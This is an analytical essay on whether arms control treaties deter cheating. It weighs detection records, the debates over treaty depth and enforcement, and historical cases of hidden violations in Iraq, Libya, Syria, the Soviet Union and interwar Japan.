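Inspectors have caught violators in practice, and without such cases, calculated detection probabilities would mean little. The clearest success at a declared site came in North Korea in 1992. Soon after the country accepted NPT safeguards, IAEA inspectors found that it had previously separated more plutonium from reactor fuel than it had declared. Using tips from other states, the agency also concluded that North Korea was probably hiding facilities. The inspectors had not been present during the separation, so they had to detect a false declaration about past activity, which is harder than monitoring a stock of material whose contents they already know.

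The evidence on the test-ban sensors is more direct. Baker reports that the network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. North Korea announced the tests itself, so analysts could compare the detections with an independent list. But six tests are a small sample. If the network had only a 61 per cent chance of detecting each test independently, it would still detect all six about 5 per cent of the time. North Korea also made no secret of its tests, and a small explosion that a state wanted to hide would be harder to detect.

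For the US-Russian treaties, the evidence is mainly the amount of checking. Ifft counts more than 850 inspections under the INF Treaty and more than 1,100 under START I. At the missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, inspectors checked over 100,000 road vehicles, about 13 a day, and 11,000 railway wagons in 21 years. A Russian official who wanted to move a banned missile through the factory gate would have had to expect inspectors to find it. But these totals measure effort, and inspectors could have made all these checks without learning anything about a missile at an undeclared plant.

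### Iklé's question about what follows detection

The main objection to the deterrence argument is that detection alone does not hurt a violator. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised it in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?". He argued that even a very high probability of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can discourage, evade or absorb the response, as *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) recounts.

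Iklé doubted that most responses to a violation would be strong enough to deter cheating. He expected economic and political sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he thought the injured states might drop them to protect other policies. He also thought people would forget violations too quickly for world opinion to be much of a threat. The injured states could respond militarily by restoring the balance that existed before the agreement, for example by resuming their own weapons programme. The violator would then be no worse off than if it had never signed, and would gain if nobody caught it. The penalty in the deterrence condition would be zero, so only certain detection could remove the incentive to cheat. Alternatively, the injured states could build enough new weapons to leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé thought this threat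 would deter more effectively, but it required the injured states to accept higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

Roberts found reasons for more optimism four decades later. Governments had created specialised bodies to handle compliance disputes, and the UN Security Council had taken on a role that Iklé had hardly anticipated. Sanctions had also become more precise. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said they had helped persuade its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures since 1961, and Roberts inferred that violations had not seemed bad enough to stop presidents from signing more.

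Even so, he concluded that the problem had hardly changed. He found few cases of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime. Efforts to deter violations had failed in "at least two important cases", Iraq and North Korea. The Security Council had at first united against Iraq, but some of its permanent members later put the oil trade ahead of disarmament. States far from a violator often felt little threat from it, so Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea, and East Asian governments little in Iraq. Many allies also distrusted American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to substantiate its "Yellow Rain" claims that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia and Afghanistan.

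North Korea later withdrew from the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons, so the inspectors' success in 1992 did not stop the programme. In Iraq, by contrast, Ifft recalls that it took a long time to convince people that there were no Scud missiles left, even though inspectors had unlimited access. By then Iraq had lost a war and was under severe sanctions, a much harsher response than most violators can expect.

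Baker's evidence suggests a partial reply to Iklé. Standard safeguards missed secret facilities in several countries, but other states discovered those countries' weapons programmes, or the governments abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. A violator that needs many years to finish a weapon gives others time to respond, even if their first response is weak. Defenders of deterrence can also point out that its successes are not visible, so Iraq and North Korea show that the threat of discovery can fail to deter, but not how often it has worked.

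### Whether the absence of attempts is evidence

A clean record cannot show whether a country was deterred from cheating or had no interest in it. The IAEA acknowledges in its information booklet that the deterrent effect of safeguards matters "in very few cases, if any". The absence of diversion therefore provides almost no evidence about deterrence for most countries the agency inspects.

States that wanted nuclear weapons are the useful cases for testing deterrence. Baker cites a count of seven that pursued them as non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None is known to have diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site, and a lack of interest cannot explain this. Most of them, including those with the most advanced programmes, relied on secret facilities, where the risk of inspection was lower.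 Deterrence would produce this pattern, and the comparison is fairly strong because the same government faced a high risk of detection at declared sites and a low risk at secret ones.

The pattern has other explanations. Ordinary reactor fuel must be processed before it can be used in a bomb, so a state may need a secret plant whether or not inspectors watch its declared sites. One route to a weapon in the IAEA's glossary starts with declared spent fuel, but the state must then extract the plutonium and turn it into metal without declaring either step. The list of seven may also be incomplete, because it would omit any state that diverted material and kept its whole programme secret.

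Two of the seven planned to divert safeguarded material, and fear of inspectors does not seem to have stopped either. Iraq planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor after the international reaction to its invasion of Kuwait. It dropped the plan when coalition bombing accidentally destroyed equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. Yugoslavia cancelled its programme before diverting any material. Safeguards may still have deterred Iraq earlier, because once it faced war and sanctions over Kuwait, the penalty for breaking them added little to its troubles and a bomb had become more valuable.

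The US-Russian treaties have no comparable group of states known to want to exceed the limits, so the absence of attempts is harder to interpret. The evidence for deterrence is better at declared nuclear sites, but it also suggests that some governments responded to inspections by moving their violations elsewhere. A low violation rate at declared sites can therefore reflect deterrence there, but it doesn't show that the state as a whole complied.

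## The case that states mostly sign what they would do anyway

Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume in *On Compliance* that states generally intend to keep their treaties and that few violations result from a calculated decision to cheat. The case for deterrence, by contrast, assumes that some parties would cheat if they could get away with it.

They call this an assumption because they think nobody can measure compliance with treaties in general. Anyone counting would have to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait, for example. But they find it plausible because governments save effort by following an established rule instead of recalculating its costs and benefits, and because officials feel bound by law. States can also refuse treaties that conflict with their interests, and their officials often spend years negotiating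 terms they can accept.

Chayes and Chayes trace most lapses to ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time needed to make changes. The Reagan administration tested missile-defence technology under its own classified reading of the ABM Treaty. Iraq's nuclear programme obtained supplies from the United States and West Germany, even though few governments were more willing or able to control such exports. START I allowed seven years for its cuts, so a count taken in the second year would be a poor measure of compliance. Chayes and Chayes therefore favour clarification, technical help and openness over sanctions. They compare treaties to American speed limits, which police enforce only against drivers well above the limit. Similarly, the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty through years of dispute over an illegal Soviet radar because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain.

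### The orchestra that plays easy pieces

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally high but dispute the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. She cannot judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also knows how difficult the pieces were.

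Governments choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one that they expect the parties to break. The depth of a treaty is how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. If most treaties are shallow, a low violation rate shows that states can keep easy promises, but not how they would behave under a treaty that required large sacrifices.

Chayes and Chayes provide some support for this argument. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty notable cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in doubt. They also observe that governments may settle for looser terms when they doubt others will comply with strict ones. Both sides therefore agree that negotiators choose terms that states are likely to comply with, but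 they disagree about whether deeper treaties would need stronger enforcement.

### Why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement

Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to explain the connection. Without a treaty, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent, and they consider equal cuts. Both gain if both cut, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by suspending the treaty for a fixed number of periods.

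Let g be the extra gain from cheating for one period, B the benefit that a country gets from the treaty in each period, and n the number of periods of punishment. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a country values a benefit in the next period at 95 per cent of the same benefit now. Cheating does not pay if

g ≤ B × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

With two periods of punishment, the sum in brackets is about 1.85. With unlimited punishment it is 19, so even a permanent suspension cannot deter cheating that gains a country more than 19 times the treaty's benefit per period. Downs and colleagues calculate that a 5 per cent tariff cut requires two periods of punishment, and that unlimited punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 per cent.

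The calculation assumes that each country always notices cheating. If it noticed only half the time, the expected punishment would halve, and unlimited suspension could offset a temptation of at most 9.5 times B, so only a shallower treaty would hold. Compliance can therefore be high even when monitoring is weak, because governments that know it is weak may avoid any treaty that would tempt them to cheat.

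### How deep the nuclear treaties were

Measuring depth requires an estimate of what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation at signing or the trend before it, and admit that both are crude. The two estimates can differ widely. Suppose a state has 1,500 missile launchers and is adding 100 a year. A five-year freeze would require no change from the number at signing, but would leave the state with 500 fewer launchers than if the trend had continued.

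| Agreement | Main requirement | Apparent depth |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Freeze on launchers for land-based long-range missiles | Shallow: the United States was building none, the Soviet Union could finish those under construction, and both could add submarine missiles |
| SALT II (1979) | Fewer launchers and bombers | Shallow: land-based missiles with several warheads could increase by 40 per cent by 1985, and total weapons by 50 to 70 per cent |
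| INF Treaty (1987) | Elimination of ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Deep |
| START I (1991) | About 30 per cent fewer delivery vehicles and 40 per cent fewer warheads | Deep compared with arsenals at signing |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or SORT (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads each by the end of 2012 | Shallow: both sides already planned or expected similar cuts |

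The SALT agreements fit the selection argument well. Downs and colleagues quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty limits and the weapons both sides planned to build. However, the SALT II talks lasted about seven years, so military planners may have adjusted their programmes to the limits they expected. In that case, the treaty had some effect before anyone signed it, and a comparison with plans at the time of signing would understate its depth.

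INF and START are harder to explain. They required large cuts and had no formal penalties, yet most parties complied for many years. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements need little enforcement, but doubt that these two were as deep as they look. The treaties' depth is measured against the behaviour of a Soviet political system that soon ceased to exist. They liken this to measuring the depth of NATO cooperation by contrasting Germany's conduct during the Second World War with its conduct afterwards. If Moscow no longer wanted the weapons, it sacrificed little by giving them up.

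This reply is more convincing for START I, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF Treaty, signed four years before the dissolution. The INF Treaty was shallow only if Soviet leaders had already lost interest in the missiles by 1987. They may have, but a critic could make the same claim about any deep treaty that a state keeps. The selection argument therefore needs evidence of changed interests other than the signature, such as budgets, internal debates or weapons the state gave up without a treaty.

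SORT is a clearer example of a shallow agreement. President Bush announced in November 2001 that the United States would reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, whatever Russia did. Many analysts expected Russia's arsenal to shrink to a similar size anyway as its Soviet-era missiles wore out. Gallagher writes in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that the Bush administration considered formal arms control unnecessary, and dangerous if it restricted weapons that the United States might need. The treaty had no verification provisions of its own, though START I inspections continued until 2009. Its limit applied only at the end of 2012, but New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, so the limit never took effect. The absence of violations under SORT is therefore almost no evidence for deterrence.

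Downs and colleagues also look for cases where rules became stricter over time. In world trade, enforcement grew stronger as the agreements became deeper. Before 1995 a country accused of breaking the rules could block a ruling against it, and members had authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, which took over that year with more demanding rules, approves retaliation unless every member objects. The model predicts this pattern, though governments that had become keener on trade might have wanted both deeper cuts in trade barriers and better enforcement.

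Oil pollution by tankers provides a closer test, because compliance changed when the method of control changed. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where few people could check, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. A new rule in 1978 required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which port inspectors could easily see, and compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that the new rule was easy to monitor and that environmental groups had gained political influence. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. The case does not separate the effects of monitoring and punishment, but shallowness alone does not easily explain the compliance, since the tanks were expensive and reduced the room for cargo.

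### Whether treaties screen or constrain

A treaty may screen states by attracting those that would comply anyway, or constrain them by changing what they do. Political scientists have tried to separate the two effects with data on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions.

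Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that this difference might reflect the kind of country that signs. Researchers can compare countries with similar economies, but they cannot directly observe factors such as a government's commitment to open markets. A committed government is more likely both to sign and to keep payments free, so the treaty may seem to cause behaviour that would have occurred anyway. Von Stein modelled signing and later behaviour together, allowing unobserved factors to influence both, and found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

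Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that treaties can screen and constrain at the same time. In an invented example, 90 per cent of signatories comply and 50 per cent of other countries behave the same way. If 80 per cent of the signatories would have complied without signing, screening explains 30 points of the 40-point gap and constraint explains 10. Evidence of screening therefore does not rule out an effect of the treaty.

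Simmons and Hopkins also criticised von Stein's method. It relies on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors are distributed, and they argued that its estimates would not necessarily approach the true value even with unlimited data. They attributed little of the difference between the two sets of results to selection bias. They compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found that signing had an effect. This comparison avoids some of von Stein's assumptions, but it can match countries only on what researchers observe, so a hidden commitment to open markets could still distort the result.

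Arms control offers much less data for either method. The IMF data cover many countries that made the same commitment at different times, whereas START I had one Soviet signatory and no comparable country that declined to sign. Von Stein's exchange with Simmons and Hopkins shows that selection is a serious possibility, but it cannot show how much of the compliance under a nuclear treaty comes from selection.

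### Which agreements monitoring makes possible

States may also leave a weapon unlimited because they cannot find an acceptable way to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without exposing too many military secrets. An inspector who looks for banned missiles at a base may also learn how to attack it. If the inspections needed to reassure one side would make the other too vulnerable, the two will not reach an agreement.

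In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other offers it a reward for not doing so. The attempt costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it succeeds, the state gains G and the new weapon becomes known. If it fails, monitoring still reveals the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out discounting, an agreement can deter cheating if

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

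where S is the largest reward that the other side can offer for compliance and withdraw after cheating. Take invented values of 2 for k, 100 for G and 20 for S. If a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, τ must be at least 33 per cent. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, τ must be at least 88 per cent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much closer monitoring.

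States can sometimes achieve this level of monitoring with their own satellites and spies. Otherwise the state under suspicion must open its facilities, which improves detection but may also help its rival win a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness carried no such risk, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. They therefore attribute the rarity of arms control to the military risk of openness.

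The negotiations they examine fit this explanation fairly well. A proposed freeze on nuclear delivery vehicles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missile launchers. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could watch under construction, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were.

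In the INF talks, the United States at first proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials later decided they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology and other secrets. The solution included inspections at one missile factory, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The deal became possible partly because both sides had reassessed what they would lose by being inspected, so a change in what Soviet leaders wanted from their missiles is not the only explanation for it.

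Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how the trade-off can prevent an agreement. To be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Iraq obstructed inspections after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it had something to hide. A state's unwillingness to accept inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it wants to cheat.

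Some possible agreements are also ruled out at an earlier stage. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it matters how they would enforce one. The arms control record therefore covers only cases in which the parties wanted a deal and could monitor it without unacceptable drawbacks. The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman discuss account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and agreements limited only small parts of them.

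The arguments of Downs and colleagues and of Coe and Vaynman both give reason not to apply the compliance rate of existing treaties to weapons that no treaty covers. But they explain compliance differently. Downs and colleagues expect states to choose treaties that they have little reason to violate, so compliance reflects mutual restraint. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would arm without an agreement. In their model, deterrence explains compliance, because monitoring makes cheating unprofitable.

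### When interests change

If states comply because they do not want a weapon, compliance should weaken when they begin to want it, even if monitoring stays the same. Downs and colleagues saw signs of this in the 1990s, when they thought the falling relative cost of nuclear weapons was weakening the nonproliferation regime. A shallow treaty can also become deep without a change to its text. A limit of 2,000 warheads does not constrain a state that plans to keep 1,500, but it becomes a serious restriction if that state decides it needs 3,000 because of a new rival or a missile defence.

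A state whose interests change may withdraw from a treaty rather than violate it. US-Soviet arms control treaties let a party withdraw at short notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in this way. States that no longer want a treaty can leave before they break any rule, which keeps the recorded violation rate low. Secret cheating is more attractive to a state that wants the other side to remain bound. To test mutual restraint, an analyst should therefore count withdrawals and refusals to renew as well as violations.

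Mutual restraint can also depend on monitoring. Suppose two states each value joint compliance at 4, arming alone at 3, joint arming at 2, and complying while the other arms at 0. Neither wants to cheat if the other complies. But if a state thinks the other will comply with probability q, compliance is worth 4q and arming is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so it should comply only if q is at least two-thirds. Inspections can keep each state's confidence in the other above that level, even though neither needs the threat of punishment to comply. If inspections stopped and confidence fell to one-half, both would arm, although both would prefer that neither did.

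Deterrence and this conditional form of restraint therefore both imply that violations should increase when monitoring weakens, but for different reasons. A state deterred only by monitoring would cheat because it expected to escape detection, even if it was sure that its rival was complying. A state that had complied on condition that its rival did the same would arm because it no longer trusted its rival to comply. Internal records might distinguish the two, as might a case in which one side lost its ability to monitor while the other kept it.

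The strategists who shaped early US-Soviet arms control expected shared interests and monitoring to work together. According to Gallagher, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in 1961 that the two superpowers shared an overriding interest in avoiding all-out nuclear war. Advocates of this approach still wanted verification to cover militarily significant violations.

A state that cheats may also face a response that the treaty text does not specify. Chayes and Chayes argue that if the Soviet Union had built a banned missile defence, the United States would have reacted with hostility across the whole relationship, and more strongly than if no treaty had existed. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, credits Downs and colleagues with showing that expecting punishment for any dramatic breach helped to sustain some US-Soviet agreements that had no formal penalties. A weak expectation can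 be enough when a treaty is shallow, because states then have little to gain from cheating. Leaders may have no wish to cheat while a weapons ministry in the same government does, and inspections may then restrain the ministry without changing the leaders' policy.

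## The case that serious violations go unseen

Some analysts doubt that states committed few serious violations, which the explanations based on deterrence and mutual restraint both assume. They argue that a low number of detected violations is weak evidence of compliance when detection is poor, as it often was. Most of their evidence comes from cases in which a war, a defector or a new government exposed violations, sometimes after inspectors had reported nothing wrong for years.

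### Secret nuclear sites in Iraq, Libya and Syria

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They accounted for the declared reactor fuel and found no diversion. During the same period, Iraq was building secret plants to enrich uranium, and it did some of the early work in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. Its main method used calutrons, machines with large electromagnets that separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then largely abandoned them as inefficient, so few analysts expected anyone to build them forty years later.

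Satellites and spies did little better than the inspectors. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites just before the bombing began in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than twenty. After its defeat, Iraq had to accept inspections anywhere, but its first declaration still left out the enrichment plants. A defector described them, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme the next month, about nine years after it began. Baker concludes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, a failure that led governments to strengthen safeguards. The IAEA could already legally request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had little information about where to look.

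Libya also passed inspections at a declared research reactor while secretly conducting uranium experiments that began in the 1980s. It later bought a bomb design and centrifuges for enriching uranium from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced the programme that December, before it had a working enrichment plant. It declared chemical weapons soon afterwards, but after Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, its successors reported mustard agent and several hundred artillery shells that he had kept back.

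Syria began building a reactor at Deir ez-Zor, in its eastern desert, around 2001 without telling the IAEA. Israeli intelligence discovered the reactor before it was ready, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and inspectors visited the site in 2008 but did not return until August 2026, as Fayez and Dincel (2026) report in *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time*. By then a new government had told the agency about leftover nuclear material, including several tons of natural uranium metal, according to UNN's *The IAEA gained access to undeclared nuclear sites in Syria*. Mediafax's *Siria construia în secret un reactor nuclear sub regimul lui Bashar al-Assad* reports that the agency found the old government had failed to declare the reactor, a plant for making its fuel and a fuel store. The agency took 19 years after the bombing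 to establish the facts.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government said it was complying, but shortly before the convention took effect it had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, to expand its work on biological weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

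The first public sign was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In 1980 the United States raised the possibility of a leak, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, and outsiders could not investigate in the city. After the Soviet collapse, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

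Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. The British and American governments at first pressed the Soviet government in private and chose not to tell the public. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation the same year, 17 years after the convention took effect.

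During this period, the US government repeatedly and publicly accused Moscow of keeping a biological weapons programme. But it lacked proof, and its unsubstantiated Yellow Rain claims had made many allies wary of such charges. An analyst who counted only violations that most governments agreed had occurred would have found none.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Disarmament was a success when measured against Syria's own declaration. Other countries helped to remove and destroy the chemicals it declared, about 1,300 tonnes, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

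The OPCW soon had reason to doubt the list. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) reports that Syria first declared four chemical agents and added a fifth after consultations. Almost three years into the process, Syria still had not adequately explained four others that inspectors had detected in samples. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin in March 2017. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria must therefore have kept some sarin or made more.

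In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights. The suspension did not lead inspectors to the hidden weapons. In June 2024, six months before President Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the OPCW (2024) was still reporting "serious concerns" about unexpected chemicals.

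The new government let inspectors in. Syria had previously declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports information that over 100 others may have been involved. Inspectors found a chemical warfare agent, and later a second one, in buried barrels. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. The attack there had forced Syria to join the convention.

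In June the government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to Syria's declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that these were unfilled and attributes the figure of more than 70 recovered bombs and rockets to Syria's own representative. Ibrahim (2026), writing for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that in early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

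Access explains most of this progress. The government handed over more than 100,000 documents and allowed interviews with people who worked on the programme. The OPCW (2026) is using such interviews and its samples to reassess the programme's full extent, with a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

That extent is still unknown. By May 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised about the declaration since 2014, and Syria was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The more than 100 locations on the list are also only suspected sites. The OPCW had visited more than 20 and thought at least four could require a declaration, but that share may not hold for the rest because inspectors gave some sites priority. The new government also has an interest in exposing its predecessor, and Russia has questioned how quickly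 the OPCW assigned blame. But the OPCW's own teams found the munitions, so the main finding does not depend on the government's word.

Syria's case supports a narrower claim than Iraq's. The OPCW never accepted the declaration as complete, so it noticed a serious violation early, but for more than a decade it could not find the hidden weapons or determine how many there were.

### Warship tonnage between the world wars

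The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, and governments reported the tonnage of their own ships. Spies could count the ships under construction but not weigh them. From the late 1920s Japan completed heavy cruisers that were roughly 10 per cent over the limit, partly because its designers had misjudged the weights. Japan later declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, although the design called for about 9,500. Robert Gordon Kaufman, a political scientist who studied American policy under the naval treaties, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

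By a rough calculation, a cruiser about 200 metres long and 19 metres wide sinks some 37 centimetres deeper if it carries an extra 1,000 tonnes. But such a ship could carry more than 2,000 tonnes of fuel, which the treaty's definition of tonnage excluded, and filling its tanks would lower it by over 70 centimetres. An observer on the quay who did not know how much fuel was on board could not tell whether the ship sat low because it was over the limit or because its tanks were full. Closer access could reveal a violation, as it did in 1936, when the Italian cruiser Gorizia docked at British-held Gibraltar for repairs and British officers discovered that it was well over the limit.

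Outsiders could examine Japan's records and surviving ships only after its defeat in 1945, about 17 years after it completed the first overweight cruisers. The cruisers broke a central limit, but the military effect was modest, since an excess of 1,000 tons on each of eight cruisers adds up to less than the tonnage of one more cruiser.

### What the monitors could have seen

Most of these violations took place where nobody was monitoring, or where monitors could not check the thing that mattered.

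| Violation | Time until clear exposure | Earlier suspicion | Monitoring at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment plants | About 9 years | Some, but not of the main method | IAEA inspections of declared sites |
| Libya's nuclear programme | About 20 years | Yes | IAEA inspections of declared sites |
| Syria's reactor | About 6 years | Little until shortly before the bombing | IAEA inspections of declared sites |
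| Soviet biological weapons | About 17 years | Public accusations from 1980 | No inspections |
| Syria's retained chemical weapons | About 13 years | Yes, from 2014 | OPCW inspections, with further access dependent on the government |
| Japan's overweight cruisers | About 17 years | Some | Japan's own figures, attachés and intelligence |

These cases are strong evidence that inspections of declared sites do not verify a whole country's compliance. They are much weaker evidence that inspectors miss violations at the sites they examine. For example, the IAEA's accounts of Iraq's declared fuel were correct when it made them.

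The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme while it was party to missile treaties that American satellites could monitor. After it collapsed, outsiders gained access to officials and papers from both fields, but no evidence has emerged of a large hidden force of long-range missiles. Better detection of missiles may explain the difference, though a laboratory is also far easier to conceal than a missile base.

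Good detection did not always prevent violations. The radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk, in breach of the ABM Treaty, was too large to hide. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude that Soviet leaders expected a response they could accept. Germany also evaded the Versailles Treaty's limits on its forces. Koch et al. write that Britain and France were tired of enforcing the treaty by 1927. A lack of public action can therefore reflect weak enforcement as well as weak detection.

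### Cases chosen because they came to light

A study of exposed violations will find in every case that a violation had been hidden. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that critics might call their four cases a "skewed sample" because all involve noncompliance. They reply that agreements without any violation have been rare over the past century. But they are counting agreements rather than opportunities to violate them, so a treaty with one late notification in thirty years counts the same as one that a party secretly ignored from the start.

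Downs and colleagues argue that easy treaties make compliance look better. Relying on exposed cases creates the opposite bias, making compliance look worse than it is, because histories of secret programmes cover only the states that had them.

A fairer test would start with occasions when outsiders gained access to a state's secrets, including those when they found nothing. Six prominent examples are Japan in 1945, Iraq in 1991, the Soviet Union around 1992, Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2024. All but Iraq in 2003 exposed violations that monitors had missed or could not prove. American and British leaders had been confident that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, but investigators searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

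Five out of six is a high share, but these states were not typical treaty parties. Wars and revolutions provided the access, mostly to dictatorships that other governments already distrusted. Koch and colleagues consider authoritarian governments more prone to noncompliance than democracies. The share may be a fair warning about such states, but analysts have no reason to expect the same share among NPT parties in general.

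### Whether a successful programme can stay secret

Baker says that states usually reveal a finished nuclear bomb, and that the programmes standard safeguards missed never produced one. This offers a reply to the argument from weak detection, because if the pattern holds generally, few undetected violations can have reached their goal.

Luck accounts for part of the pattern. Iraq lost its programme because it invaded Kuwait and then lost a war, and neither event had anything to do with safeguards. If Saddam Hussein had waited a few years, he might have had a bomb before anyone outside Iraq knew about the calutrons. Israel and South Africa show that a state can keep a finished weapon secret. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed them only in 1993. Neither country had joined the NPT when it built its weapons, so neither was violating it, but their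 secrecy shows that governments do not always want the publicity that Baker expects.

The reply is much weaker for chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet Union had biological weapons for many years and apparently saw no need to announce them. Syria had agreed to give up its chemical weapons, and admitting that it still had some would have hurt it politically. Other states learned that Syria still had sarin largely because Syria used it. A state that held such weapons in reserve for a major war would give outsiders no such evidence.

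### How many violations might still be hidden

Exposed cases set a minimum for the number of serious violations that monitors missed, but they do not set a maximum. Suppose that K missed violations have come to light, and that each missed violation had a probability r of doing so. The expected number still hidden is then

K × (1 − r) / r

For the six violations in the table, this gives less than one unseen violation if r is 90 per cent, six if it is 50 per cent and 18 if it is 25 per cent. We cannot estimate r from these cases because the table includes only violations that came to light.

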